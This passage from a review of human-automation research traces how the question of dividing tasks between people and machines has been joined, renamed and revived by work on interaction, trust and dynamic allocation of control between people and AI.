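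### Replacement, addition, renaming or return

Some researchers wanted interaction to replace allocation. Dekker and Woods told designers to stop asking who does what, but the field did not follow them. Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude that designers should help people and robots coordinate "rather than simply divide functions", but in the same review they say that designers must decide which functions to give the robot and which to leave with the person, and how the division should change during the work. Many researchers gave up the idea of a fixed division. De Winter and Dodou quote William Rouse, who asked in 1994 why a task should belong to only one performer if either could do it acceptably.

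New names account for part of the apparent change. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines "human-machine collaboration" as people and machines working towards shared goals through interaction, and "human-machine teaming" as a partnership that pursues a shared objective through interaction and communication. An observer in a control room would struggle to tell the two apart, and the 2026 audits found that "team" itself covers very different arrangements. But renaming does not explain the work on situation awareness or trust. Endsley's method of freezing a simulation and Lee and Moray's equation for trust made it possible to measure things that researchers in 1951 could only describe.

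The history is best described as adding new questions about interaction to the old one of how to divide tasks. In a pandemic triage simulation covered in Kargarnovin and colleagues' review, experimenters addressed both by varying how decisions were divided between people and an AI and measuring the effect on the people. Teams reported more engagement and control when the AI advised them, or when they chose which cases to pass to it, than when it made all the decisions.

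Interest in allocation also appears to be returning. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task, and called for research on how to assign those parts. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe a simulated driving experiment in which a program switched control between person and AI only when one was about to break a safety rule. The combination outperformed either one driving alone.

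Work on allocation had continued throughout, so calling this a return is misleading. Unlike the Fitts list, the newer methods allocate each case or moment separately, often by rules a program has learned from data. They also make allocation harder to separate from interaction because, for example, a driver has to know whenever the program has changed who is driving.
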